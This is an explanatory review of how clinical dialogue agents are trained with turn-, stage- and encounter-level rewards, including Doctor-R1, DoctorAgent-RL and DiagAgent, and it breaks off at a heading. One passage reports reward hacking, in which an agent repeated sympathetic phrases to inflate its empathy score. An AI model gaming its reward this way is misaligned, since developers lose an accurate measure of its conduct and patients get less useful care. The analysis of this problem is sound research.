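# Multi-dimensional rewards for clinical dialogue agents, and whether training on parts of a consultation carries over to the whole

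## What happens in a consultation and how a reward scores it

A clinical dialogue agent is a language model that takes the doctor's part in a consultation. It asks a patient questions, interprets the answers and works towards a diagnosis and a plan. Developers usually start from a model that already has broad medical knowledge (the base model) and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model conducts many practice consultations, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more frequent. The patient in these consultations is usually a second language model that answers from a written case file.

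A doctor should be right, but also reasonably quick and considerate, so many developers score several qualities at once. Each quality is a reward dimension, and common choices are accuracy, efficiency and empathy. Developers differ on how to measure and combine these qualities, and on how much of the consultation the reward should cover.

### An encounter, stage by stage

*ResidencyRL* (2026), by Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google, includes a simulated patient named Wendi, a 33-year-old office administrator. She opens a telehealth chat because both her lips have swollen overnight. Two weeks earlier, she started lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug.

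The agent first takes a history. It starts with Wendi's breathing, throat and tongue, because swelling near the airway can kill. It then asks when the swelling began and whether she has itching or hives, and she has neither. When the agent asks about medicines, she mentions only a blood pressure pill. The drug's name is the decisive fact, but her case file has the simulated patient withhold it until the doctor asks for it directly, so an agent that doesn't ask never learns it.

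The agent uses the history to build a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible explanations. Wendi's list includes an allergic reaction, a hereditary swelling disorder and a side effect of lisinopril. Lisinopril can cause this kind of swelling, called angioedema, because it blocks an enzyme that breaks down bradykinin, which then builds up (Tou, DeMott and Palacios, 2025, a case report and review). Wendi has no hives, which makes the drug a more likely cause. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tou and colleagues report that only 18% of affected patients develop symptoms in their first month on such a drug, and that the mean delay is a year. The cause matters for treatment, since antihistamines, steroids and epinephrine usually do little for the drug-induced form.

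Tests come next, but no laboratory test confirms that lisinopril is the cause. Blood tests can exclude the hereditary disorder, and *Late-Onset Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitor-Induced Angioedema in a General Practitioner's Practice* (Tirāne and Tirāns, 2026) describes using them for a man whose swelling began seven years after he started a related drug. Wendi's agent orders no tests during the chat and reserves those blood tests for a recurrence. For other complaints, such as chest pain, choosing tests is a large part of the work.

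The agent then diagnoses lisinopril-induced angioedema and writes a management plan: stop the drug immediately, send Wendi to an emergency department where staff can watch her airway, switch her to another class of blood-pressure drug, and follow up within 48 hours. The last two stages are advising the patient on what to avoid and which warning signs need urgent help, and writing the record, usually as a SOAP note (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). In the published transcript, the agent files a full plan and note for a clinician but tells Wendi only that a provider will soon discuss the next steps.

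The whole consultation, from the opening complaint to the plan, the advice and the record, is one encounter. A sub-task is a part of the encounter that developers train by itself, such as asking questions or ordering tests.

### Choosing questions and deciding when to stop

The agent has only the conversation so far to work from, and each question reveals a little more about the illness. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the consultation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting in steps when the true state is hidden. The hidden state is the patient's condition, the observation is the dialogue so far, and an action is whatever the agent says next.

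Knowing when to stop is part of the skill. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, put a price on delay. In their simplified clinical tasks each question costs 0.03, and the reward is

R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions),

where U is the value of the final action given the patient's true condition. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81. Another question pays only if its answer can be expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03.

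To use invented figures for Wendi's case, suppose an allergy and a drug reaction look equally likely, the right plan is worth 1, the wrong plan is worth 0.2, and each question subtracts 0.03. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 on average. Asking for the name of the pill first raises that to 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, if the answer shows which of the two it is. A further question that could not change the plan would only lose another 0.03. An agent that acts before asking for the name shows premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis or action before gathering the evidence it needs.

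Murphy and Saenz can compute the ideal sequence of questions exactly, because they wrote down every probability in their simulator. Nobody can do that for a real patient, or for a simulated one who answers in free text.

### The training loop

Training needs an agent, a simulated patient and a scorer. The simulated patient receives the case file, but the agent does not. The two exchange messages until the agent concludes or reaches a turn limit. The scorer then checks the agent's conduct against the case file. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores the agent's conduct against written criteria. Some developers also run the scorer after every message. An optimization algorithm uses the scores to adjust the agent, and the process repeats with new cases.

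The usual algorithm in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same case several times. Each attempt is a rollout, and GRPO turns its reward r into an advantage A by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four rollouts of Wendi's case score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.224. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the agent's words in the two better rollouts more probable and its words in the two worse ones less probable, and the effect is larger for the best and worst rollouts. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift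 from a reference copy.

Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. Rollouts scoring 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 would receive the same four advantages, although they are nearly alike. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this magnifying effect in groups whose scores vary little. When rollouts are close, small inconsistencies in a judge's scoring can therefore influence training. If all four rollouts blame lisinopril and earn the same marks for accuracy, accuracy has no effect on the comparison, and tone or length determines which of them training reinforces.

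### Process rewards, outcome rewards and reward scope

An outcome reward scores the result once, at the end of the consultation. GRPO then gives every word the agent produced in that rollout the same advantage. If the agent asked for the name of the pill and three pointless questions, a correct diagnosis reinforces all four questions equally. Murphy and Saenz identify this as a credit assignment problem, and it is the main argument for giving feedback earlier.

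A process reward scores the agent's steps along the way. In *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm normalizes the step scores across the whole group and credits each word with the sum of the normalized scores still to come in its rollout. The developer decides what counts as a good step. Lai and colleagues have an evaluator score every turn on eight qualities, including safety, information gathering, and empathy and clarity, and add an outcome reward for the diagnosis. Murphy and Saenz instead reward questions that reduce uncertainty about the hidden condition, measured as entropy. If two explanations are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. A question whose answer shows which one is right earns credit for the full bit, but repeating it earns nothing.

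The two labels do not fully describe a reward, because a developer can also wait until the end and have a judge grade the questioning, the tone and the note from the complete transcript. That score arrives once, like an outcome reward, but much of it measures how the agent conducted the consultation. A separate term, "reward scope", is useful for the part of the consultation that a reward covers.

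| Reward scope | What the score covers in Wendi's case |
|---|---|
| Turn | One message, such as the question about the pill's exact name |
| Fragment | A slice of the dialogue, such as the exchange about her medicines |
| Stage | All of the history-taking, or the choice of tests, or the naming of the diagnosis |
| Encounter | Everything from the swollen lips to the plan, the advice and the note |

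Scoring only a small part of a consultation makes it easier to tell which behaviour earned the reward, but it can miss inconsistencies between parts. For example, the note may correctly identify lisinopril as the cause of the patient's problem while the plan leaves out stopping the drug. A reward that covers both the note and the plan can catch this error.

### Turning qualities into numbers

Accuracy is the easiest dimension to check because the case file contains the answer. Lai and colleagues give 1.0 for the correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one (the right illness is on the list but not at the top) and 0.0 for a wrong one. Scoring still requires judging whether two phrases name the same disease, and a language model often does this. For example, "lisinopril-induced angioedema" and "ACE-inhibitor-induced angioedema" describe the same problem in Wendi.

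Wendi's diagnosis is also more certain than most diagnoses in a clinic, but only because it is written in her file. Tirāne and Tirāns describe drug-induced angioedema as a diagnosis of exclusion, and cite a study in which 41% of patients with this diagnosis turned out to have another cause.

A management plan is harder to mark. Wendi's agent advises against angiotensin receptor blockers, a related class of blood-pressure drug, because they might provoke the same reaction. Tou and colleagues consider them a reasonable alternative, and their patient went home on one and recovered. Both plans stop lisinopril and watch the airway, so a judge can check those items against the file. But a judge with a single model answer for the replacement drug would mark down a defensible choice.

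*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency by counting the questions in a consultation and the tokens, or word fragments, that a model generates. A model can be more efficient on one count and less efficient on the other. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked fewer questions per consultation than GPT-4o (6.7 against 9.6) but used far more tokens (about 11,300 against 184) because it reasoned at length before speaking. Both counts are exact, but neither has a known right value, because the correct number of questions depends on the patient.

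The case file contains no correct answer for empathy, so Gong and colleagues have an LLM judge read the dialogue and score care, respect and emotional awareness from 1 to 5. The result is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 4 becomes 0.75 if the scale is linear. Murphy and Saenz describe a language model's opinion as a learned judgement that can carry the judging model's own biases, and say that communication quality may need human judgement. How closely the score tracks real empathy is a separate question, but it does measure something other than accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.77 for empathy and GPT-4o 0.52, while GPT-4o's questioning led to slightly more correct diagnoses.

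### The tests that researchers use

Researchers compare agents on a handful of shared tests, and these differ in how much of an encounter they examine.

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers seven themes and five axes of quality, including accuracy, completeness and communication.

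Gong and colleagues' test, MAQuE, focuses on how well an agent questions patients. It has 3,000 simulated patients, some of them vague, forgetful or upset, and it scores task success, inquiry proficiency, dialogue competence, efficiency and patient experience. The agent asks up to ten rounds of questions, and GPT-5 then makes the diagnosis so that the agent's diagnostic skill cannot hide poor questioning. GPT-5 was right 40% of the time from the opening complaint alone, 69% after GPT-4o had questioned the patient, and 85% from the full case file.

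AgentClinic, by Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), adds tests to the conversation. *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents* (2024) describes how the doctor agent talks to a patient agent, requests results from a measurement agent and names a diagnosis, which a moderator agent marks. In the benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026), the doctor has 20 turns by default, and the diagnosis is marked only as right or wrong.

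CRAFT-MD turns written exam cases into conversations. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 cases in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, with one model playing the patient, another grading the diagnosis, and medical experts reviewing a sample of the dialogues. When GPT-4 had to get the facts by asking questions instead of reading the written case, its accuracy fell from 82% to 63% on four-option questions and from 49% to 26% without answer options. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the gap shows why developers train models on dialogue.

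In the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which comes from medical schools, actors play patients from a script and examiners score each candidate on a fixed form. Tu and colleagues adapted it to remote consultations to test AMIE, Google's research system for clinical conversation. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* reports that their scoring covered history-taking, diagnosis, management, communication and empathy. This covers far more of the consultation than a test of diagnosis alone, but it requires people to play the patients and do the marking.

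### The disagreement about scope

Lai and colleagues reward every turn and add a final score for the diagnosis, because they think a single reward is not enough for learning over a long dialogue. The Chinese company Baichuan has trained its medical models on fragments of a consultation and, more recently, on one stage after another, which keeps each training problem manageable. Liévin and colleagues reward the complete consultation. They argue that turn-by-turn supervision cannot teach an agent when to move from history-taking to investigation, and that earlier multi-dimensional rewards covered only isolated sub-tasks, no matter how many qualities they scored.

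This dispute is partly about cost and convenience, and partly about an empirical question. An agent that has learned the parts of a consultation separately may then be able to conduct a whole one, or decisions that span the parts, such as when to stop asking questions and what plan the history justifies, may improve only when the reward covers them too.

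## The case for scoring every turn on several dimensions

Suppose two rollouts of Wendi's case both end with the right diagnosis. In one, the agent asks for the name of the pill by its third question and explains why it keeps returning to her breathing. In the other, it works through a general checklist, asks about itching twice, does not get to the pill until the tenth turn, and never reassures her. If the reward scores only the diagnosis, both rollouts earn the same, and training does not favour the better one. Such a reward also does not solve the credit assignment problem.

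Lai and colleagues argue for turn-level scoring from these gaps. They divide a doctor's competence into hard skills (the decision) and soft skills (the questioning and the manner), reward both, and claim that training the questioning also improves the decisions. A few months earlier, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had argued more narrowly in *DoctorAgent-RL* that models trained on recorded consultations copy the pattern of a doctor's questions without learning which question is worth asking next. To address this, they let the agent practise and scored each question by whether the patient could answer it.

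### A point for every answered question

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, against a simulated patient that runs on the same model. The reward for a consultation is

R = accuracy + information + compliance,

where

accuracy = 5 × (F1 of the diagnosis + F1 of the recommendation),

information = +1 for each question the patient answers and −2 for each question the patient refuses,

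compliance = −2 for each badly formatted question and −5 for reaching the turn limit without a diagnosis.

F1 measures word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that occur in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that the agent used. It runs from 0 to 1, so accuracy is worth at most 10 points. Feng and colleagues chose word counting to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its developers wanted. A fixed formula is harder to exploit than an LLM judge, but it is a crude test of whether an answer is medically correct. If the reference is "lisinopril angioedema", the wrong diagnosis "hereditary angioedema" scores 0.5, while the correct "swelling caused by lisinopril" scores only 0.33.

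The information term depends on the simulated patient's instructions to refuse any question that is unrelated to the complaint or repeats an earlier one. Every other question earns a full point, however little it narrows the diagnosis. Murphy and Saenz's entropy reward, by contrast, gives nothing for an answer that leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

In an invented example, an agent that asks Wendi four answerable questions and one repeated question gets 4 − 2 = 2 points for information. If its diagnosis and recommendation have F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.4, accuracy adds 4.5, for a total of 6.5. An agent that asks seven answerable questions and writes the same conclusion gets 7 + 4.5 = 11.5. Feng and colleagues call the information term a reward for "information acquisition efficiency", but it favours longer consultations within the turn limit.

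It also only partly solves the credit problem. Feng and colleagues score each turn, but they add up the points and describe one reward for each complete dialogue. If GRPO compares those totals, even a question that the patient refused to answer gets some of the credit for a good consultation.

A turn limit also discourages rambling during training. Each practice consultation has a random limit of two to ten turns, and the agent is reminded how many remain. Before this stage, the agent was trained on 1,000 recorded consultations to which another model, DeepSeek-V3, had added written reasoning.

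The cases come from MTMedDialog, a dataset that Feng and colleagues assembled from three collections of real Chinese consultations. They dropped conversations of fewer than three turns, removed noisy passages and translated the rest into English, which left 8,086 cases for training and 2,082 for testing. Digestive complaints make up 1,290 of the test cases and skin diseases only 20, so the overall score mostly measures performance on digestive complaints.

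In the test, a larger Qwen model compares the agent's diagnosis and recommendation with the reference on a scale from 0 to 5, and the result is multiplied by 20. The main results, with several ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed), are these:

| Model | Average score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| DoctorAgent-RL | 53.9 | 8.6 |
| Same, with a fixed turn budget | 52.7 | 8.5 |
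| Same, without the recorded consultations | 48.4 | 5.8 |
| Same, without reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 9.0 |
| Base model | 42.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 3.8 |

Diagnoses scored higher than recommendations, 58.9 against 48.9. Their average of 53.9 is about 2.7 on the original scale, where 3 means the answer shares part of the reference's meaning but differs in important ways. The agent beat GPT-4o but asked more than twice as many questions. Feng and colleagues credit their training with a 36.7% gain in "proactive questioning efficiency" over the base model, which is almost exactly the percentage rise in the number of turns, from 6.3 to 8.6.

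The length of the consultation does not explain the whole improvement, though. The version without reinforcement learning had longer consultations but scored 6.5 points lower, so training with a reward clearly taught the agent something beyond asking more questions. BioMistral, an older medical model that kept repeating itself, scored only 28.6 in 9.1 turns.

The ablations remove stages of training or the varying turn budget, but never a term of the reward, so they don't show whether scoring individual questions helped. An agent trained on the F1 scores alone might have done just as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training in simulated dialogue than for scoring individual questions.

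### Eight scores and a veto

Feng and colleagues' reward does not cover the agent's manner or the safety of its advice. Doctor-R1, which Lai and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, adds both to its reward. The agent, the simulated patient and the judge all run on Qwen3-8B, and training used 100,000 simulated dialogues of up to ten turns.

After each turn, the judge reads the conversation so far, a reference reply from a doctor, and the agent's response, including the private reasoning that precedes the message. It then gives eight scores between −5 and +5. The weights are 1.0 each for safety, reasoning and medical accuracy, 0.8 for information gathering, 0.7 each for completeness and faithfulness to the reference reply, and 0.5 each for empathy and humility (not claiming more certainty than the evidence allows).

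The weights come into play only if the turn passes a veto, a rule that replaces the whole score with a fixed penalty when a critical dimension fails:

- if safety is below 0, the turn scores −1.0;
- if safety passes but reasoning or medical accuracy is below 0, the turn scores −0.75;
- otherwise, the turn scores (sum of weight × score) / 31.

The divisor is the highest possible weighted sum, 5 × 6.2, so a perfect turn scores 1. At the end, the agent also receives the diagnosis reward of 1, 0.5 or 0. Lai and colleagues present the two rewards separately and don't say how to weigh them against each other.

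One of their examples shows how the score is calculated. A woman with high blood pressure may have a narrowed kidney artery, but she refuses imaging for privacy reasons and asks for an alternative. The agent asks sensible questions about her kidneys but ignores her request. The judge gives 4 for safety, reasoning, accuracy, faithfulness and humility, 3 for information gathering and completeness, and 2 for empathy. The weighted sum is 22.3, which is divided by 31 to give a score of 0.719. Perfect empathy would have raised the score only to 0.768, so empathy adds only a little to the score of a turn that is already sound.

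A failed safety check affects the score far more. In another example, a patient with a month of bronchitis mentions over-the-counter medicines without naming them. The agent asks whether steam helps and whether the patient wheezes. The judge gives 4 for accuracy and 3 for reasoning but −2 for safety, because the agent did not ask which medicines the patient was taking. The weights alone would have produced a score of 0.33, but the veto lowers it to −1.0. Lai and colleagues intend this result, since good marks can offset a dangerous error in a weighted sum.

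But the bronchitis case also shows a weakness of judging one turn at a time. The agent had asked a question, and it could have asked about the medicines in its next message. A judge that sees only the conversation so far has to decide whether an omission is a mistake or just a question left for later. Wendi's agent, for example, rightly asks about her breathing before her pills.

The safety criterion also limits what the agent can learn. Under the judge's instructions, recommending a specific medication is one of the grounds for the lowest safety score. That is a reasonable precaution for a chatbot, but a doctor's plan often has to name a drug.

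Scoring empathy at every turn also allowed reward hacking. Early in training, the agent repeated sympathetic phrases that raised its empathy score but added little information. Lai and colleagues reviewed about 50 high-scoring dialogues a day and adjusted the vetoes and weights in response. They report that later reviews showed the changes were effective, but they don't report how often the agent repeated such phrases before and after.

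The published description of the learning algorithm has a flaw of its own. Lai and colleagues say that they used GRPO, but the loss they print is

L = −log( e^R(chosen) / Σ e^R(all responses) ),

averaged over the training data. This is a contrastive loss, a kind that rewards a wide gap between one preferred item and its rivals. The standard GRPO objective multiplies each advantage by the change in the probability of the agent's words, as Feng and colleagues' version does. The printed formula contains rewards but no such probability, so by itself it gives no direction in which to adjust the agent. Elsewhere in the paper, Lai and colleagues describe comparing responses with the group's average, and their software has a GRPO option, so they probably ran the usual algorithm and printed the wrong equation.

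### Removing the turn scores

Doctor-R1 also stores past turns that earned high rewards and adds two of them to the agent's prompt when a similar situation arises, which makes its results harder to interpret. The ablations test this store and the process reward separately. The HealthBench results come from 500 English-language cases.

| Version | HealthBench average | MAQuE accuracy | MAQuE empathy |
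|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-R1 | 36.29 | 60 | 93.8 |
| Without the process reward | 32.61 | 52 | 63.2 |
| Without the store of experience | 31.69 | 56 | 82.2 |
| Base model | 25.13 | 49 | 43.2 |

Without the process reward, which scores each turn, empathy falls by 30 points and accuracy by eight, leaving accuracy only three points above the base model. The fall in empathy is the clearest result in either paper, and it fits the fact that rewarding only the final diagnosis does not encourage an agent to be considerate. The HealthBench score falls by only 3.7 points, slightly less than when the store of experience is removed.

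The accuracy result deserves more caution. Every accuracy figure that Lai and colleagues report for MAQuE is a whole percentage, which would fit a sample of 100 cases. If the sample is that size, the difference between 60% and 52% is only eight cases, which could easily be due to chance.

In a further experiment, Lai and colleagues removed the veto from the reward but kept the weighted sum, and the share of responses with a negative safety score rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. The share was also 1.8% when they removed the whole process reward. By this measure, the eight weighted scores added no safety without the veto. However, across 500 cases, the rise is from four unsafe responses to nine.

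Setting the weights for empathy and humility to zero instead lowered the HealthBench communication score from 47.16 to 39.40, almost as low as the 39.05 of the agent with no process reward. Empathy fell from 4.39 to 3.88 out of 5, while safety hardly changed. This is good evidence for having separate dimensions, because the agent got worse on the qualities that the reward no longer scored and kept the others. However, the empathy and safety scores come from the same judge that supplied the reward, and an agent trained to satisfy a judge should score well with it. The communication score is a better check because a different judge, GPT-4.1, graded it.

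The tables also show signs of errors. One row of thirteen HealthBench scores appears twice, once for an agent trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and once for an agent that retrieves past experience by similarity alone. An agent trained on 10,000 simulated patients also has the same scores as one that had no reinforcement learning. Perhaps the same run served in two comparisons, or someone copied a row into the wrong place. The communication score of 39.40 appears in both the PPO row and the experiment on empathy and humility, which makes the result of that experiment less secure.

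### Do better questions lead to better decisions?

Lai and colleagues call it a key finding that "enhancing inquiry capability improves decision-making". This is plausible, since an agent that never learns of the lisinopril can hardly diagnose its side effect. In their tests, Doctor-R1's accuracy rises from 36% after one turn to 58% after five and 60% after ten, so the patient's answers clearly help. There is much weaker evidence for their claim that training an agent to ask better questions improves its decisions.

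The main evidence for scoring every turn is that removing the process reward lowers accuracy. But information gathering accounts for only 0.8 of that reward's total weight of 6.2, while medical accuracy and reasoning together account for 2.0. Removing the whole reward therefore also removes most of the direct training in medical correctness. A cleaner test of information gathering would set only its weight to zero, but the published ablations do not include this.

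Exam results suggest that something besides better questioning may also have raised accuracy in the consultations. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, the score rose from 63.5% for the base model to 83.5% for Doctor-R1. On medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, it rose from 70% to 85%. These questions supply all the facts in advance, so better questioning cannot explain the gains.

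MAQuE should separate questioning from diagnostic skill, because GPT-5 makes every diagnosis. Lai and colleagues say they used the official script, but their figures do not fit that design well. They report accuracy after one turn of 36% for Doctor-R1, 33% for GPT-4.1 and 26% for Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters. In Gong and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 40% from the opening complaint alone. Either Lai and colleagues had a harder sample or they did not use GPT-5 for the diagnoses. The agents may have made their own diagnoses, in which case the accuracy score mixes the two skills.

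MAQuE also measures how much of the relevant information an agent's questions cover, and coverage has little connection with accuracy here. Of the four commercial models compared, GPT-5 had the lowest coverage (29.5) and the highest accuracy (67).

Doctor-R1 matched GPT-4.1's accuracy of 60 despite lower coverage (38.5 against 46.0). The process reward raised coverage by only 2.4 points, a small increase to explain an eight-point gain in accuracy.

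### Comparisons with larger models

Lai and colleagues highlight a 25-point lead over Baichuan-M2 in communication on HealthBench, 47.16 against 22.11. Baichuan-M2's score is doubtful. Communication is one of HealthBench's seven themes, and Baichuan-M2's theme scores run from 8.90 to 28.24, yet its overall average is 33.16. If each case belongs to a single theme, the average over all cases cannot be higher than the highest theme score. Grok-4 has the same problem, with an average of 33.03 and no theme above 24.25.

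The results on HealthBench Hard, a set of 300 harder cases, add to the doubt. Baichuan-M2 scores 30.80 for communication, higher than on the ordinary cases, while GPT-5 drops from 57.12 to 30.41. Baichuan-M2 also beats Doctor-R1 on the hard cases, both in communication (30.80 against 25.27) and overall (23.68 against 18.73).

HealthBench's separate score for communication quality, which applies across all the themes, gives a safer comparison. Doctor-R1 leads by 64.15 to 58.01 on the ordinary cases and by 63.86 to 60.26 on the hard ones. These leads are respectable for a model a quarter of the size, but they are much smaller than 25 points.

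Doctor-R1's gain over its base model is more convincing than the ranking, because the gain appears on both sets of cases and the same training raised another model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 13.73 to 20.76 on HealthBench.

One of the published dialogues shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring criteria. A 35-year-old man complains of a cough and turns out to have coughed up half a litre of blood. As soon as he gives the amount, Baichuan-M2 tells him to contact the emergency services. It scores 0.40 because it did not ask about injuries or blood thinners and used no empathic wording. Doctor-R1 asks two more questions after learning the amount, then sends him to an emergency room with some words of support, and scores 0.90. Lai and colleagues present this as an example of strategic questioning, but many clinicians would prefer the faster referral.

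### What people thought of the agents

Five paid annotators without medical training compared pairs of anonymous dialogues, choosing the better one for coherence, clarity, empathy and adherence to the role of a doctor. Doctor-R1 ranked first on all four against four other models. Lai and colleagues regard this as consistent with the automated results, but only the empathy result clearly matches them. The MAQuE judge had scored Doctor-R1 below GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Baichuan-M2 on each of the other three qualities. The annotators may have noticed something the judge did not detect, or a warm tone may have influenced their choices on those three.

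Two licensed physicians rated the agents' clinical competence from 1 to 5. Doctor-R1 averaged 4.30, close to Baichuan-M2 (4.31) and above GPT-5 (4.05), although both are much larger models. It scored highest of the three for safety (4.20) and information gathering (4.60), but its score for medical accuracy (4.00) was half a point below Baichuan-M2's.

These averages come from few ratings. The comparison used 40 cases, and GPT-5's four marks are all exact multiples of one ninth, which suggests about nine ratings per mark. The physicians' rankings also agreed only weakly with those of the judge used to train Doctor-R1, with a rank correlation of about 0.24.

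## The case for rewarding one stage of the consultation at a time

Doctor-R1's reward depends on a language model's rating of every turn, and that model's ratings agreed only weakly with those of the physicians who rated the agent. Developers can avoid part of this problem by training an agent on a narrower task, such as only ordering tests and naming a diagnosis. Hospital records offer a more reliable check on that task because they list the tests a patient had and the diagnosis that followed, whereas few records show how a considerate doctor would have worded the questions.

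A narrow task also makes credit easier to assign. If an agent orders three tests and then misses the diagnosis, only a few decisions could have caused the error.

Short tasks also take less compute to train on. GRPO needs several rollouts of each case, and consultations in Liévin and colleagues' training can run to 60 messages. With five rollouts per case, a single comparison can require up to 300 messages. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses five rollouts, but its agent, DiagAgent, only orders tests and names a diagnosis, and has a limit of 12 rounds.

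### Ordering tests in a simulated hospital

DiagAgent starts with a written summary of the patient's complaint and history. In each round it either requests an examination or gives its diagnosis.

Hospital records alone cannot support this kind of practice because the agent may request a test, such as a CT scan, that the patient never had. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, DiagGym, on 114,239 patient records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database that they use for emergency and intensive care cases. DiagGym uses the patient's background, the true diagnosis and the results so far to generate a plausible result for whatever the agent requests next.

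Three physicians reviewed a sample of 100 simulated cases. At least two of them found the results clinically coherent in 95% of DiagGym's cases, compared with 54% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. DiagGym takes about half a second on one graphics processor to produce each result, while DeepSeek-V3 takes the equivalent of 63 seconds.

The reward for a rollout is

R = diagnosis + 0.5 × examination + turn,

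where

diagnosis = 1 if the final diagnosis is correct and 0 otherwise,

examination = F1 of the tests ordered, compared with a reference list,

turn = 0.1 if the agent finishes within 12 rounds and 0 otherwise.

F1 here applies to tests, whereas Feng and colleagues applied it to words. The score combines precision (the share of the tests the agent ordered that are on the reference list) with recall (the share of the tests on the reference list that the agent ordered).

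Suppose the reference list for a patient with chest pain contains an ECG, a troponin test, a chest X-ray and a blood count. An agent that orders the ECG, the troponin test and a head CT has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 of 0.57. If it also reaches the right diagnosis in time, its reward is 1 + 0.29 + 0.1 = 1.39. An agent that reached the right diagnosis without ordering any of the listed tests would get 1.1, while one that ordered all four but reached the wrong diagnosis would get 0.6.

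Qiu and colleagues describe the turn term as a reward for using fewer turns, but the reward is the same for two rounds as for twelve. Within the limit, precision is the main deterrent to unnecessary tests.

### What changed when the tests earned credit

To see what each reward contributed, Qiu and colleagues trained the same models with and without the examination reward. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B are these, in percentages except for the rounds:

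| Training | Rounds | Precision | Recall | F1 | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 1,000 example cases | 8.4 | 33.0 | 47.2 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| Same, then diagnosis reward | 4.5 | 37.1 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 60.4 |
| Same, then both rewards | 5.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 61.5 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with an accuracy of 59.41% and an F1 of 32.76% for the diagnosis reward alone, and an F1 of 46.86% for both rewards. Adding the examination reward therefore raised F1 by 11 or 14 points, depending on which figures are right.

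With only the diagnosis reward, accuracy rose by 24 points, but the choice of tests did not improve. The agent learned to stop after about half as many rounds, and it missed more of the tests on the reference list. In the two other models that Qiu and colleagues trained, F1 barely changed until the reward included test choice. Doctor-R1 similarly became less empathetic when its reward no longer included empathy. These results support a separate reward for test ordering. They also suggest that an agent may not improve at skills its reward leaves out, and DiagAgent's reward leaves out treatment plans and advice to the patient.

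The examination reward raised accuracy by about one point, well within the margin of error, so agreeing more closely with the record hardly helped the agent find the diagnosis. A different set of tests may have worked just as well. Or DiagGym may have made diagnosis too easy. It is given the true diagnosis when it generates each result, so even a poorly chosen test might return a revealing answer.

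The largest DiagAgent, with 14 billion parameters, correctly diagnosed about 63% of 750 held-out MIMIC-IV cases, more than 10 points ahead of the nearest competitor. Its lead was smaller on 1,507 cases from other sources, where it scored 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.1%. When Qiu and colleagues gave the agent the reference tests with their real results and asked only for the diagnosis, it correctly diagnosed 88% of the MIMIC-IV cases. Like GPT-4 in the CRAFT-MD tests, it did much worse when it had to gather the evidence itself.

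### Records do not show the best order of tests

*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that records typically give the final diagnosis and the test results but no preferred sequence of actions. This makes a record an incomplete answer key, since the doctor may have ordered one test out of habit and overlooked a better one.

Qiu and colleagues partly deal with this by having DeepSeek-V3 select the tests most informative about the final diagnosis and leave out routine ones. Because this selection uses hindsight, it could drop a test that sensibly ruled out a dangerous alternative diagnosis. An agent that ordered the same test would then lose precision.

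*MedAction* (2026) instead checks what the agent concludes from a test. After each result, the agent updates its leading hypothesis. A test that appears in the record earns credit only if the update does not move that hypothesis further from the true diagnosis, as measured on PrimeKG, a network of medical knowledge. The share of tests that led to an update in the wrong direction was 15.2% when the reward measured only overlap with the recorded tests, and 4.6% with the new reward.

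Some fall was to be expected, because the reward penalizes almost exactly what this figure counts. The check can also unfairly penalize an agent that correctly interprets a misleading result, since a reasonable doctor's suspicion sometimes moves away from the correct diagnosis before returning to it. But it does distinguish a test the agent understood from one it merely ordered. These reinforcement learning experiments were added to *MedAction* later and are not in the peer-reviewed version.

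*Salus*, which Gao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, splits the decisions in test ordering among three cooperating roles. One considers possible diseases, another decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the third proposes useful tests. The Hugging Face model card for *Salus-7B* lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, with supervised training followed by GRPO. Liévin and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning as step by step, on about 8,600 cases from patient records.

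Step-by-step training suits this task because an agent can fail at it in several ways. If it chooses its tests well but stops too early, for example, the feedback can be limited to the decision to stop.

### Comparing each turn with a reference

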